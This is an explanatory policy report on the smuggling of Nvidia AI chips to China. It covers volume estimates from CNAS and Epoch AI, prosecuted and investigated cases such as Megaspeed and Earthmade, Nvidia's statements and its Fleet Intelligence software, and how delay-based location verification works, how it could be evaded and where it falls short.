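Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers have built models from court cases, news reports and sellers' claims. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the number smuggled to China in 2024 at about 140,000. Its estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

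The researchers simulated two smuggling routes many times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from plausible ranges each time. On one route, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers in third countries. On the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, order large quantities from server builders or chip makers, and send some of the chips on to China. Where possible, the researchers based the number of front companies and the size of their orders on reported cases.

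CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS describes this data as patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips. If the median estimate is right, smuggling supplied about 10 percent of the AI training compute that China acquired in 2024, though the range is 1 to 40 percent.

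In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI gives a newer and larger estimate, that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a more powerful B200 counts as more than one. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI compute. That share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it is not directly comparable with the Institute for Progress forecast of 7 percent by the end of 2027.

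Epoch AI reached the figure by combining two calculations. One adds up the chips in known diversion cases, discounts the total for false or overstated allegations, and scales it up for undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each is likely to sell in a year. The median results were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The calculation from known cases depends heavily on the detection rate, meaning the share of diverted chips that investigators and journalists have found. Epoch AI puts this rate at about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. At 25 percent, every 100,000 chips in known cases imply a total of 400,000. The total would be a million at 10 percent and 125,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI bases its estimate of the rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it acknowledges that the evidence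 is not enough to determine the rate.

About 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the case list come from two cases, those of Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which faces no charges. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors specify that $510 million worth of servers reached China, but Epoch AI assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion because prosecutors also say that most of the servers the intermediary ordered went there.

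Other estimates are fairly close. For 2024, Epoch AI's median is 169,000 physical chips, compared with about 140,000 from CNAS. For 2025, its median is 280,000, compared with 216,000 from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method to calculate sales within China.

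Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so an importer there has less reason to hide them from customs than an exporter in Malaysia does.

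The gap could also have innocent causes. Importing countries often record where goods originally came from, while exporting countries record where they are going next. A server made in Malaysia and sent to China through Hong Kong might therefore appear in one set of figures and not the other. The statistics do not show which servers contained controlled chips.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government and corporate records. It identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes. Together with the criminal cases, these findings are good evidence that large-scale smuggling has taken place, but they are much less useful for estimating the total.

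### How the known cases came to light

Megaspeed may be the largest case after Super Micro. According to press figures quoted by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove that Megaspeed diverted any chips, because some may have been in storage, in transit or at places Nvidia had not visited. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

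The US Commerce and Justice Departments gave their account of the Megaspeed case in a joint statement, reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems identified activity that might involve diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check there with Singapore law enforcement officers. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges in the statement, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours* also mentions that Megaspeed was blacklisted in November 2026, without specifying the list.

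A smaller case became public on October 1, 2026, when US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California company. Prosecutors allege that he and others used false paperwork to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The servers allegedly went first to countries including Malaysia and Singapore, where they did not need a license, according to Khaleej Times' *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026). The first leg could therefore look like an ordinary export.

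In one example from the indictment, reported in Gameblog's *Un PDG californien de la tech arrêté*, the owner allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million in January 2024, supposedly for a Malaysian company. Two months later, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. If that account is accurate, the official had evidence of the diversion about two and a half years before another government made an arrest.

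Other cases have involved sums from a few million dollars to several hundred million:

| Case and date | Alleged value | Alleged route | How it came to light | Legal status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore server case, early 2025 | $390 million | Through Singapore | Not stated | Three people charged with fraud in 2025 | CNAS |
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | About $1 million in payments from one Chinese company, plus other sums | Through Singapore and Malaysia | Not stated, but the company failed a BIS end-use check | Two people charged | Morrison Foerster |
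| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | Nearly $4 million in transfers from China | Declared for Malaysia and Thailand | Not stated | Four people charged | Morrison Foerster |
| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million | From US warehouses to mainland China and Hong Kong | Not stated | Several people charged, at least one guilty plea | Morrison Foerster |
| Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | Over $300 million | Through Malaysia and Singapore | Not stated | Owner arrested and charged | Tom's Hardware |
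| Megaspeed, investigation since 2024 | About $1.7 billion worth of chips unaccounted for, by Epoch AI's estimate | Suspected diversion from data centers in Southeast Asia | Commerce Department monitoring | Criminal investigation, no charges announced | Business Today, Epoch AI |

Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China. According to the joint US statement on Megaspeed, American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration.

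Public accounts of most of these cases do not include what first made investigators suspicious. The clearest exception is Megaspeed, which Commerce's monitoring systems flagged before the inspection, although the departments did not specify what data those systems use. In the ALX case, a BIS end-use check found a problem, but it is not clear whether that check started the investigation. In the Super Micro case, Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the indictment. Nobody has credited a discovery to a chip registry or a remote location check.

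Records have been more useful for reconstructing schemes than for stopping them. Prosecutors cite bank transfers, emails, false contracts and export forms, which investigators can collect once they know whom to suspect. By then the chips have often been gone for years. ALX allegedly shipped chips from October 2022 to July 2025, and the Janford group allegedly operated for more than two years. Some of the warning signs were visible earlier. ALX's founders set up the company 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips ALX exported, and ALX named freight forwarders as the final customers.

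A visit from the manufacturer has not always prevented chips from being diverted. Epoch AI's count of cases includes a reported $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment had been properly installed.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only schemes that current methods were able to find, and some of them seem careless. A front company with a plausible history, a real data center and consistent paperwork would be much less likely to be found.

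### What Nvidia has acknowledged

Until late 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly dismissed the problem of chip diversion. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In November 2025 he said Nvidia had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found no diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. On October 29, 2026, he said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs Megaspeed had deployed.

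Sampling known data centers is a poor way to look for chips that have left them. Every GPU at a site may be genuine while others are missing, and Nvidia would notice only if it compared the number of GPUs it counted with the number it had sold. Sales through distributors and resellers make that comparison harder.

Huang spoke more cautiously in a closed House interview on December 1, 2026. In his opening statement, he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. Reports differ on whether he conceded that Nvidia's own chips had been diverted. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks said in a written statement that Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China through diversion. But WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe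 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports Meeks as saying that Huang acknowledged the diversion of American chips without specifically mentioning Nvidia's.

Two days later, Huang acknowledged the smuggling at a public Senate hearing: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it" (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). He blamed companies far down the supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed but had found no proof that it smuggled chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang also testified that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked.

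His account is consistent with how US law divides responsibility. If the smugglers buy from customers of Nvidia's customers, Nvidia can sell the chips, later learn that some are in China, and still not have broken the law. The hearing did not settle whether Nvidia had warning signs about Megaspeed before June 2025.

### Ways to make the record more complete

The strongest records today are the inventory logs and twice-yearly reports that BIS requires from Data Center Validated End Users. An inspector can compare a facility's log with the export filings and ask about any difference. But only operators that seek approval take part, and smugglers have strong reasons not to seek it.

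In 2025, CNAS proposed a broader requirement that companies notify BIS whenever they export or reexport a controlled AI chip or transfer its ownership. BIS could require this under its existing powers. In the Malaysian example, the reseller would report its sale of 50 servers and name the buyer. If the buyer then secretly sold 20 of them, BIS would not know at once, but its records would still list the buyer as the owner of all 50. An inspector could ask the buyer to produce the servers, and the buyer could not easily claim to have sold the missing ones lawfully.

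Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS keep a central chip registry of serial numbers and owners, which it could compare with companies' reports to find contradictions and patterns of diversion. If a company had registered 10,000 chips but its inventory log listed only 9,400, BIS could ask about the other 600 by serial number.

Such a registry would ideally include reexports, but that depends on foreign companies and governments, some of which may refuse to cooperate. It would also contain only what owners declared. A company that secretly sold a chip could leave its entry unchanged, and a smuggler could copy a genuine serial number onto another device. Officials would need a way to check some entries against the chips themselves.

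Investigators can also hide a tracker in a suspicious shipment. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had done this with some server shipments they considered at high risk of diversion to China. A tracker can work while the chips are boxed and switched off, when they cannot answer a signal from a location-checking server. But investigators have to pick the right shipment in advance, and smugglers may find and remove the tracker. Trackers are therefore better suited to building a case against a suspected group than to monitoring the whole trade.

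People inside a smuggling company may know more than any of these records show. CNAS recommended paying whistleblowers through a program modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's. Tips to the SEC program have contributed to at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. CNAS also suggested letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a reward program at BIS. People whose original information led to successful enforcement could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. CNAS estimates that several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have brought penalties of more than $200 million, which would mean a reward of at least $20 million. The reward would be much smaller if the violator were a foreign shell company that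 never paid its fine.

The bill would protect employees from retaliation and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report. BIS would probably need more staff to meet that deadline, given its backlog of unfinished end-use checks.

The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House, which does not appear to have acted on it by early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists the three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed on December 3 to attach to the annual defense legislation, and this bill is not among them. One of the three, the Chip Security Act, would instead require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

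## How can a chip's location be checked from a distance?

Officials who want to check an entry in a chip registry can send an inspector or ask the owner to ship the chip back. If the chip is running in a data center, it usually has a network connection, so they can also send it a message from a distant computer. The hard part is getting an answer that the owner can't fake, because someone who has smuggled a chip to Shenzhen will want it to look as if it is still in Singapore.

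### Why satellite positioning works poorly

A phone finds its position by comparing radio signals from several satellites. In good conditions, the US Global Positioning System (GPS) is accurate to about 3 meters, which is far more precise than an export official needs. But AI chips in data centers probably could not receive satellite signals consistently, because of the metal and radio interference around them, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 comparison of location methods by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Chip makers would also have to find room for an antenna.

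An operator could run a cable from a GPS antenna on the roof to the servers, but officials would still have to trust the result, because a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position and the operator would control the receiver. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them and make the receiver calculate a false position, which is called spoofing. One research team built a working spoofer for about $200. In 2013, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

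Officials could instead look up the chip's internet address or check which Wi-Fi networks and phone towers are in range. An owner can defeat these checks by sending the chip's traffic through a computer in another country, or by imitating the Wi-Fi and phone signals of another place. A researcher fooled such a system with less than $120 of equipment, according to IAPS.

IAPS therefore favors delay-based location verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a known server to calculate the chip's maximum distance from that server. This is much less precise than GPS, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers depending on the method. Its advantage is that an owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light.

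### How the chip proves which chip it is

A fast reply is useful only if it came from the right chip. Proving this requires attestation, the same cryptographic check that could expose a dummy server during an inspection. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and records a matching public key. The chip can sign a message with its secret key, and the public key lets anyone check the signature but not produce one. A valid signature shows that the message passed through a device holding that chip's key. Attestation can also show which firmware the chip is running.

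James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the secret key is already on the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). Nvidia could add the location check through a firmware update, without changing the hardware.

The check itself has five steps:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
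2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The chip sends the signed number back.
4. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new and unpredictable. Otherwise, a smuggler could have the chip in Shenzhen sign answers in advance and store them on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would reply almost at once. A random number forces the message to travel to the chip and back. The server times the exchange, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

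Most AI chips cannot run the exchange alone. A later implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven academics, has the general-purpose processor (CPU) in the same server pass the challenge to the AI chip and forward the signed answer. This is safe as long as the CPU cannot copy the secret key or use it remotely. Newer products that put the CPU and AI chip together reduce the risk because the two cannot be far apart.

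### Turning a delay into a distance

Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum, and no signal can go faster. The challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to return, so the chip can be no farther away than a signal could travel in half the measured time:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a data center in Singapore has bought some chips, and a landmark server in Singapore sends one of them a request and gets a signed reply 5 milliseconds later. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, which is about 300 kilometers away.

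If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 6,000 kilometers away. That range includes Singapore and almost all of China, so the measurement cannot show whether the chip is in Singapore on a slow connection or in Shenzhen on a fast one.

A message from Singapore to Shenzhen and back takes at least 17.3 milliseconds, so a faster reply means the chip is not in Shenzhen. Ruling out all of China requires a reply in less than about 13 milliseconds, because the nearest Chinese territory, the island province of Hainan, is only about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore.

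Most internet traffic travels through optical fiber, where light moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. An official who assumes that the whole path is fiber gets a tighter limit from the same reply:

| Round-trip time to Singapore | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance through fiber | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km | No |
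| 15 ms | 2,250 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only if part of the path is faster than fiber |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km | Yes |

The fiber limit is less secure because radio and laser links can carry a signal faster than glass does. No signal can beat the speed-of-light limit, but more chips will fail to meet it even though they are where their owners say they are. When IAPS experimented with real network delays, it found that nearby devices would often, perhaps more than half the time, reply too slowly to prove they were nearby.

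In one of IAPS's examples, a chip in Tokyo answers a landmark in Osaka with a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds. Assuming the signal travels at fiber speed, the chip is within 933 kilometers of Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. At the speed of light, the limit would be about 1,400 kilometers, which would not rule out Shanghai, about 1,360 kilometers from Osaka.

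In a second example, the Japanese buyer has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai. The one-way time to Osaka rises to 24.24 milliseconds, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometers away, even at fiber speed. This does not prove that the chip is in China, but it leaves that possible, so officials should find out why the delay is so long.

### Why landmarks have to be close

Messages on the internet rarely take the shortest path, because their routes depend on commercial arrangements between network companies. They may also wait in queues. In one of IAPS's examples, a packet from Moscow to New York goes through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covers 11,050 kilometers, although the direct distance is about 7,500. In another, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. In 356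 milliseconds, a signal moving at the speed of light could travel 53,400 kilometers and back, and that one-way distance is more than the circumference of the Earth.

Each extra millisecond of delay adds 150 kilometers to the speed-of-light limit on the chip's distance, whether the delay comes from network queues or from the chip computing its signature. A landmark in the same city reduces the delay because the message passes through fewer networks. With a landmark in Tokyo, the choice between the speed of light and the speed of fiber would probably not have mattered.

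The landmark's connection also matters because some data centers send traffic through a private network before it reaches the public internet, and some internet providers route domestic traffic through another country. The implementation outline therefore recommends placing landmarks in data centers with direct links to the providers that chip owners use.

Repeated measurements can remove some of the noise. Under the outline's procedure, each landmark times about 20 exchanges and keeps only the fastest, since congestion can only add to a delay. Landmarks also time messages to one another. Because the distances between them are known, these timings show how far a message usually travels in a given time on local networks. A curve based on the timings then gives a maximum distance for each delay, set so that about 95 percent of the observed distances fall below it.

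This makes the estimate more precise, but the limit becomes statistical rather than physical, since about 5 percent of the landmark pairs are farther apart than the curve allows. An official can use the estimate to decide which chips to investigate, but it is weaker evidence than a reply that arrives too soon to have come from China at any physically possible speed.

Landmarks need to be densest near restricted countries. IAPS thinks several landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from China and Russia. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, it suggests one landmark for each major city or subregion.

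Some sites are too close to a border even for that. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometers from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if a chip replied in less than 0.67 milliseconds. That leaves almost no time for network delays or for the signature. For such sites, the outline suggests adding more landmarks or using satellite positioning after all, with an antenna that receives the authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites.

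### Locating a chip and ruling out a country

IAPS distinguishes finding a chip with no prior idea of its location from confirming that it is not in a restricted country, which is easier and needs much less evidence.

To locate a chip, officials need it to reply to several landmarks in different directions. Each reply defines a circle around that landmark, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. If the overlap is small enough, officials can compare it with the address in a chip registry. They might also find a large group of chips running at an undeclared site, although IAPS thinks this would require locating chips to within a few kilometers.

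One fast reply to one landmark can be enough to rule out a country. The chip in the Singapore example could be anywhere within 750 kilometers of the landmark, which rules out China. The test works in any area that is farther from the nearest restricted territory than the maximum distance officials calculate from the chip's reply.

Showing that a chip is outside China is easier than locating it, and also harder to cheat at. The chip has to reply quickly to pass, and an owner who deliberately slows its replies makes it fail, because the delay only makes it look as if it could be farther away. When officials are trying to locate a chip, the owner can use delays to shift the place where the circles overlap, by slowing the replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which attackers moved an apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometers and had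 a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

Officials can therefore set a maximum reply time for each area and clear any chip that replies within it. A slower reply leaves the chip's location unresolved and is a reason to ask questions. AI Frontiers points out that an extremely slow reply may be suspicious, because the chip could then be almost anywhere in the world.

This narrower test cannot detect every kind of diversion. If a company in Singapore resells a chip in Kuala Lumpur without the required US license, the chip can still pass because it is outside China.

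Location checks may still make some broader restrictions unnecessary. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that chip owners could use them to show cheaply that they still have their chips. If the United States could trust those checks, it would have less reason to extend export controls to third countries because of smuggling. The checks would also reveal only a chip's rough location to the landmarks, and nothing about the data or programs on it.

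### Accuracy, prototypes and costs

Most tests of the method have located ordinary computers on the internet. The implementation outline cites a 2022 study that located machines in Europe with a median error of less than 100 kilometers, using 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 computers. A 2024 study achieved similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. IAPS cites a median error of less than 10 kilometers where the landmarks are very well placed.

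Errors of this size are small enough to distinguish Japan from China. But half of a study's estimates have errors larger than the median, and the largest errors would concern an investigator most. Europe and the United States also have dense, well-connected networks, so the results may not carry over to Malaysia or Indonesia. Much of the earlier research also assumed a far weaker opponent, such as a cloud company that secretly moves customers' data abroad to save money. According to the outline, accuracy in each permitted country still needs testing.

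Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 with a prototype that Avellar and Grunewald describe as rudimentary but successful. The prototype's landmarks ran on Google's commercial cloud service, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so a working system might be able to rent its servers instead of building them. The prototype is good evidence that an H100 can sign and return a timed challenge. But a small demonstration can't show how often chips that are where they should be would fail the check across hundreds of data centers, or how well the system would resist a determined smuggler.

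Cost estimates have risen since 2024. IAPS first estimated that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It assumed several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those rates, 50 landmarks would cost at most $150,000 to install and $325,000 a year to run.

The more recent IAPS figures are under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. According to Transformer, the second figure covers 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. The newer estimate is therefore based on several times as many landmarks, at an annual price per landmark nearly four times the top of the earlier range.

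Even at the highest of these figures, $12.5 million a year, a network would take less than 3 percent of the budget requested for BIS. The figures cover only software and servers, so BIS would need more money to investigate the chips that failed the test.

Delay-based verification also burdens chip owners less than the alternatives do. It is the only location method that Avellar and Grunewald rate as both highly effective and not invasive. A timed challenge takes a fraction of a second, and officials could repeat it every day.

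### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers software that could do part of this work. The company announced it in December 2025, in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, as an optional service to help data centers monitor the performance, temperature and power use of their GPUs. The announcement emphasized maintenance, but TRT World reported that month that an Nvidia official had also described a location feature. The feature would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia. It would work first on Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was looking into supporting older ones.

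The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A customer installs a program that sends data from its servers to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view its GPUs by site. Nvidia says the software can also check that nobody has altered a GPU's firmware. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch a GPU off. Jacobs thought it unlikely to hinder smuggling much, because operators could decline to install it.

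In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. But Nvidia still did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

On November 30, the day before Jensen Huang's interview in the House, Nvidia said in *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* that it would require all "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence. These companies, which specialize in renting out AI computing power, would use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and that it would continue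 its own visits to customers' sites.

The requirement is a change because neoclouds can no longer refuse the software on the grounds that it is optional. Its effect will depend on details that Nvidia has not announced. The company gave no enforcement procedures or penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It also did not give a start date or specify how customers would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It is unclear whether the process will include the delay-based estimates that an Nvidia official described a year earlier.

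Coverage is another weakness. The system now includes 100,000 GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but in May it supported attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Converge Digest. That leaves out the H100 and H200, the Hopper chips that appear in several of the smuggling cases. The H100 prototype suggests that the hardware can perform attestation, so Nvidia may be able to add it through software.

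The requirement also reaches only customers that Nvidia can identify as neoclouds. A shell company that buys a few servers from a reseller probably won't enroll, and a buyer in Shenzhen certainly won't. The system could be more useful against a real cloud company that sends some of its chips to China. If someone compared the enrolled chips with complete sales records, BIS could ask about any GPUs the company had bought but could not verify.

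The Chip Security Act could turn this kind of check from a company policy into a legal requirement. Eastland notes that Nvidia and other members of an industry group had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

### What it means when a chip does not answer

A chip can answer a challenge only when it has power and a network connection. It can't answer from a box, an aircraft or a warehouse, so a smuggler can move it to China without triggering a suspicious reply. Avellar and Grunewald consider this the method's main blind spot. It is serious because smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them.

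Officials could still spot a problem from chips that never report. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went to China in April and May 2025, months before the Commerce Department's inspection. If the buyer had been required to connect its servers within, say, 60 days of delivery, the replicas could not have replied in their place, and thousands of missing replies might have exposed the problem by the end of July.

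But a missing reply has many possible causes. The chip may be a spare, or it may have failed. The network may be down, or the owner's firewall may be blocking the landmark, as most firewalls do by default. The owner may also have sold the chip lawfully and forgotten to report it. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing-center study, staff would replace about 450 of every 100,000 GPUs each year, and those GPUs would permanently stop replying.

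To reduce this confusion, the implementation outline would require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip. Officials would also repeat a suspicious measurement over several hours or days before acting on it. IAPS also suggests watching for sudden changes in response time. If a chip has responded in 4 milliseconds for a year and then starts taking 30, someone may have moved it, although a change in the data center's network could have the same effect.

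A timed challenge is therefore most useful for deciding which chips to inspect. Avellar and Grunewald would use it as a continuous first check on a whole fleet of chips, followed by a video or on-site inspection where something looks wrong. This would suit an agency with as few inspectors as BIS, provided that most chips in their declared locations responded quickly enough to need no further inspection.

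### How an owner could fake a reply

A cheater who obtained a chip's secret key could copy it to an ordinary computer near the Singapore landmark. The computer would sign each challenge correctly and answer within a few milliseconds, so the chip would appear to be near the landmark while it was actually running in Shenzhen.

Petrie told AI Frontiers that the key is small and difficult to remove because it is on the die. But Tee and Happel write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. They propose recognizing each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

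A cheater without the key might try to make the real chip answer faster. One way is to lease dark fiber, which is installed but unused optical cable, to avoid the detours and queues of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. That may be affordable for a company hiding thousands of chips, and many large organizations already lease such lines.

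Dark fiber could defeat a location check based on ordinary internet traffic, but not one based on the speed of light. Even over a perfectly straight cable, a round trip between Shenzhen and Singapore would take about 26 milliseconds, because light moves more slowly in glass than in a vacuum. The speed-of-light test rules out Shenzhen only for replies below 17.3 milliseconds, so the cable could not produce a reply fast enough to mislead it. The cable could defeat a statistical curve based on ordinary internet traffic if that curve ruled out Shenzhen for a 26-millisecond reply. An official who wants protection from dark fiber therefore has to accept that a larger number of honest chips will fail.

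A smuggler could also take control of landmark servers and make them report any reply time. IAPS cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent location by about 700 kilometers. Landmarks inside China would be especially vulnerable because the state could get physical access to them. Officials don't need landmarks there if they only want to confirm that chips are outside China.

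Relying on a single landmark server is risky. One fast reply is enough to rule out China if the server hasn't been compromised, but one compromised server could clear any number of smuggled chips. Requiring fast replies to two or three landmarks run by different companies would make this kind of cheating much harder. It would also require more landmarks in each area, and more chips that hadn't been smuggled would fail the check because one of their connections was slow.

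## What does a chip's location fail to show?

Even a location check that nobody could fool would show only where a chip is. An official who judges a chip's use from its location will be right in two of the four possible cases:

| Where the chip is | How someone uses it | Example | What an official would infer | Is the inference right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted place | Permitted use | A Malaysian bank detects fraud with H100s in Kuala Lumpur | No misuse | Yes |
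| Permitted place | Forbidden use | A data center in Kuala Lumpur rents 2,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company without the required license | No misuse | No |
| Forbidden place | Permitted use | A retailer in Shenzhen recommends products with smuggled H100s | Probable misuse | No |
| Forbidden place | Forbidden use | A Chinese military unit designs weapons with smuggled H100s | Probable misuse | Yes |

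The military example is close to reported events. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites a New York Times report that China's armed forces had tried to buy advanced Nvidia chips before and after the US controls began. They reportedly wanted the chips for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games.

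In the Shenzhen example, the smuggling is illegal no matter how harmless the use is. But BIS exempts commercial recommender systems from its November 2026 data-center control, so a data center in another country could provide the same service to the retailer under that exemption.

Chips can also be in China lawfully. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba by May 2026. If Alibaba received its chips and used some to recommend products, a location check would show only that they were in China. Officials could not assume the use was harmless, because the Pentagon lists both firms as Chinese military companies.

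If officials wrongly suspect the retailer, they waste an inspector's time. Wrongly clearing the data center in Kuala Lumpur is probably worse, because officials have no reason to look further once it passes the check.

### Renting instead of buying

In the Kuala Lumpur example, the customer has remote access to the chips, meaning it uses them over a network from somewhere else. It opens an account with a data center, sends its data and programs, and downloads the finished model. The chips stay in Malaysia with the company that lawfully bought them, so they would pass an inspection, a serial-number audit, and a location check.

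For years, BIS did not treat remote access to computing power as an export, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. It gave that advice in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 BIS issued a rule requiring a license to export advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether that included chips rented to Chinese customers.

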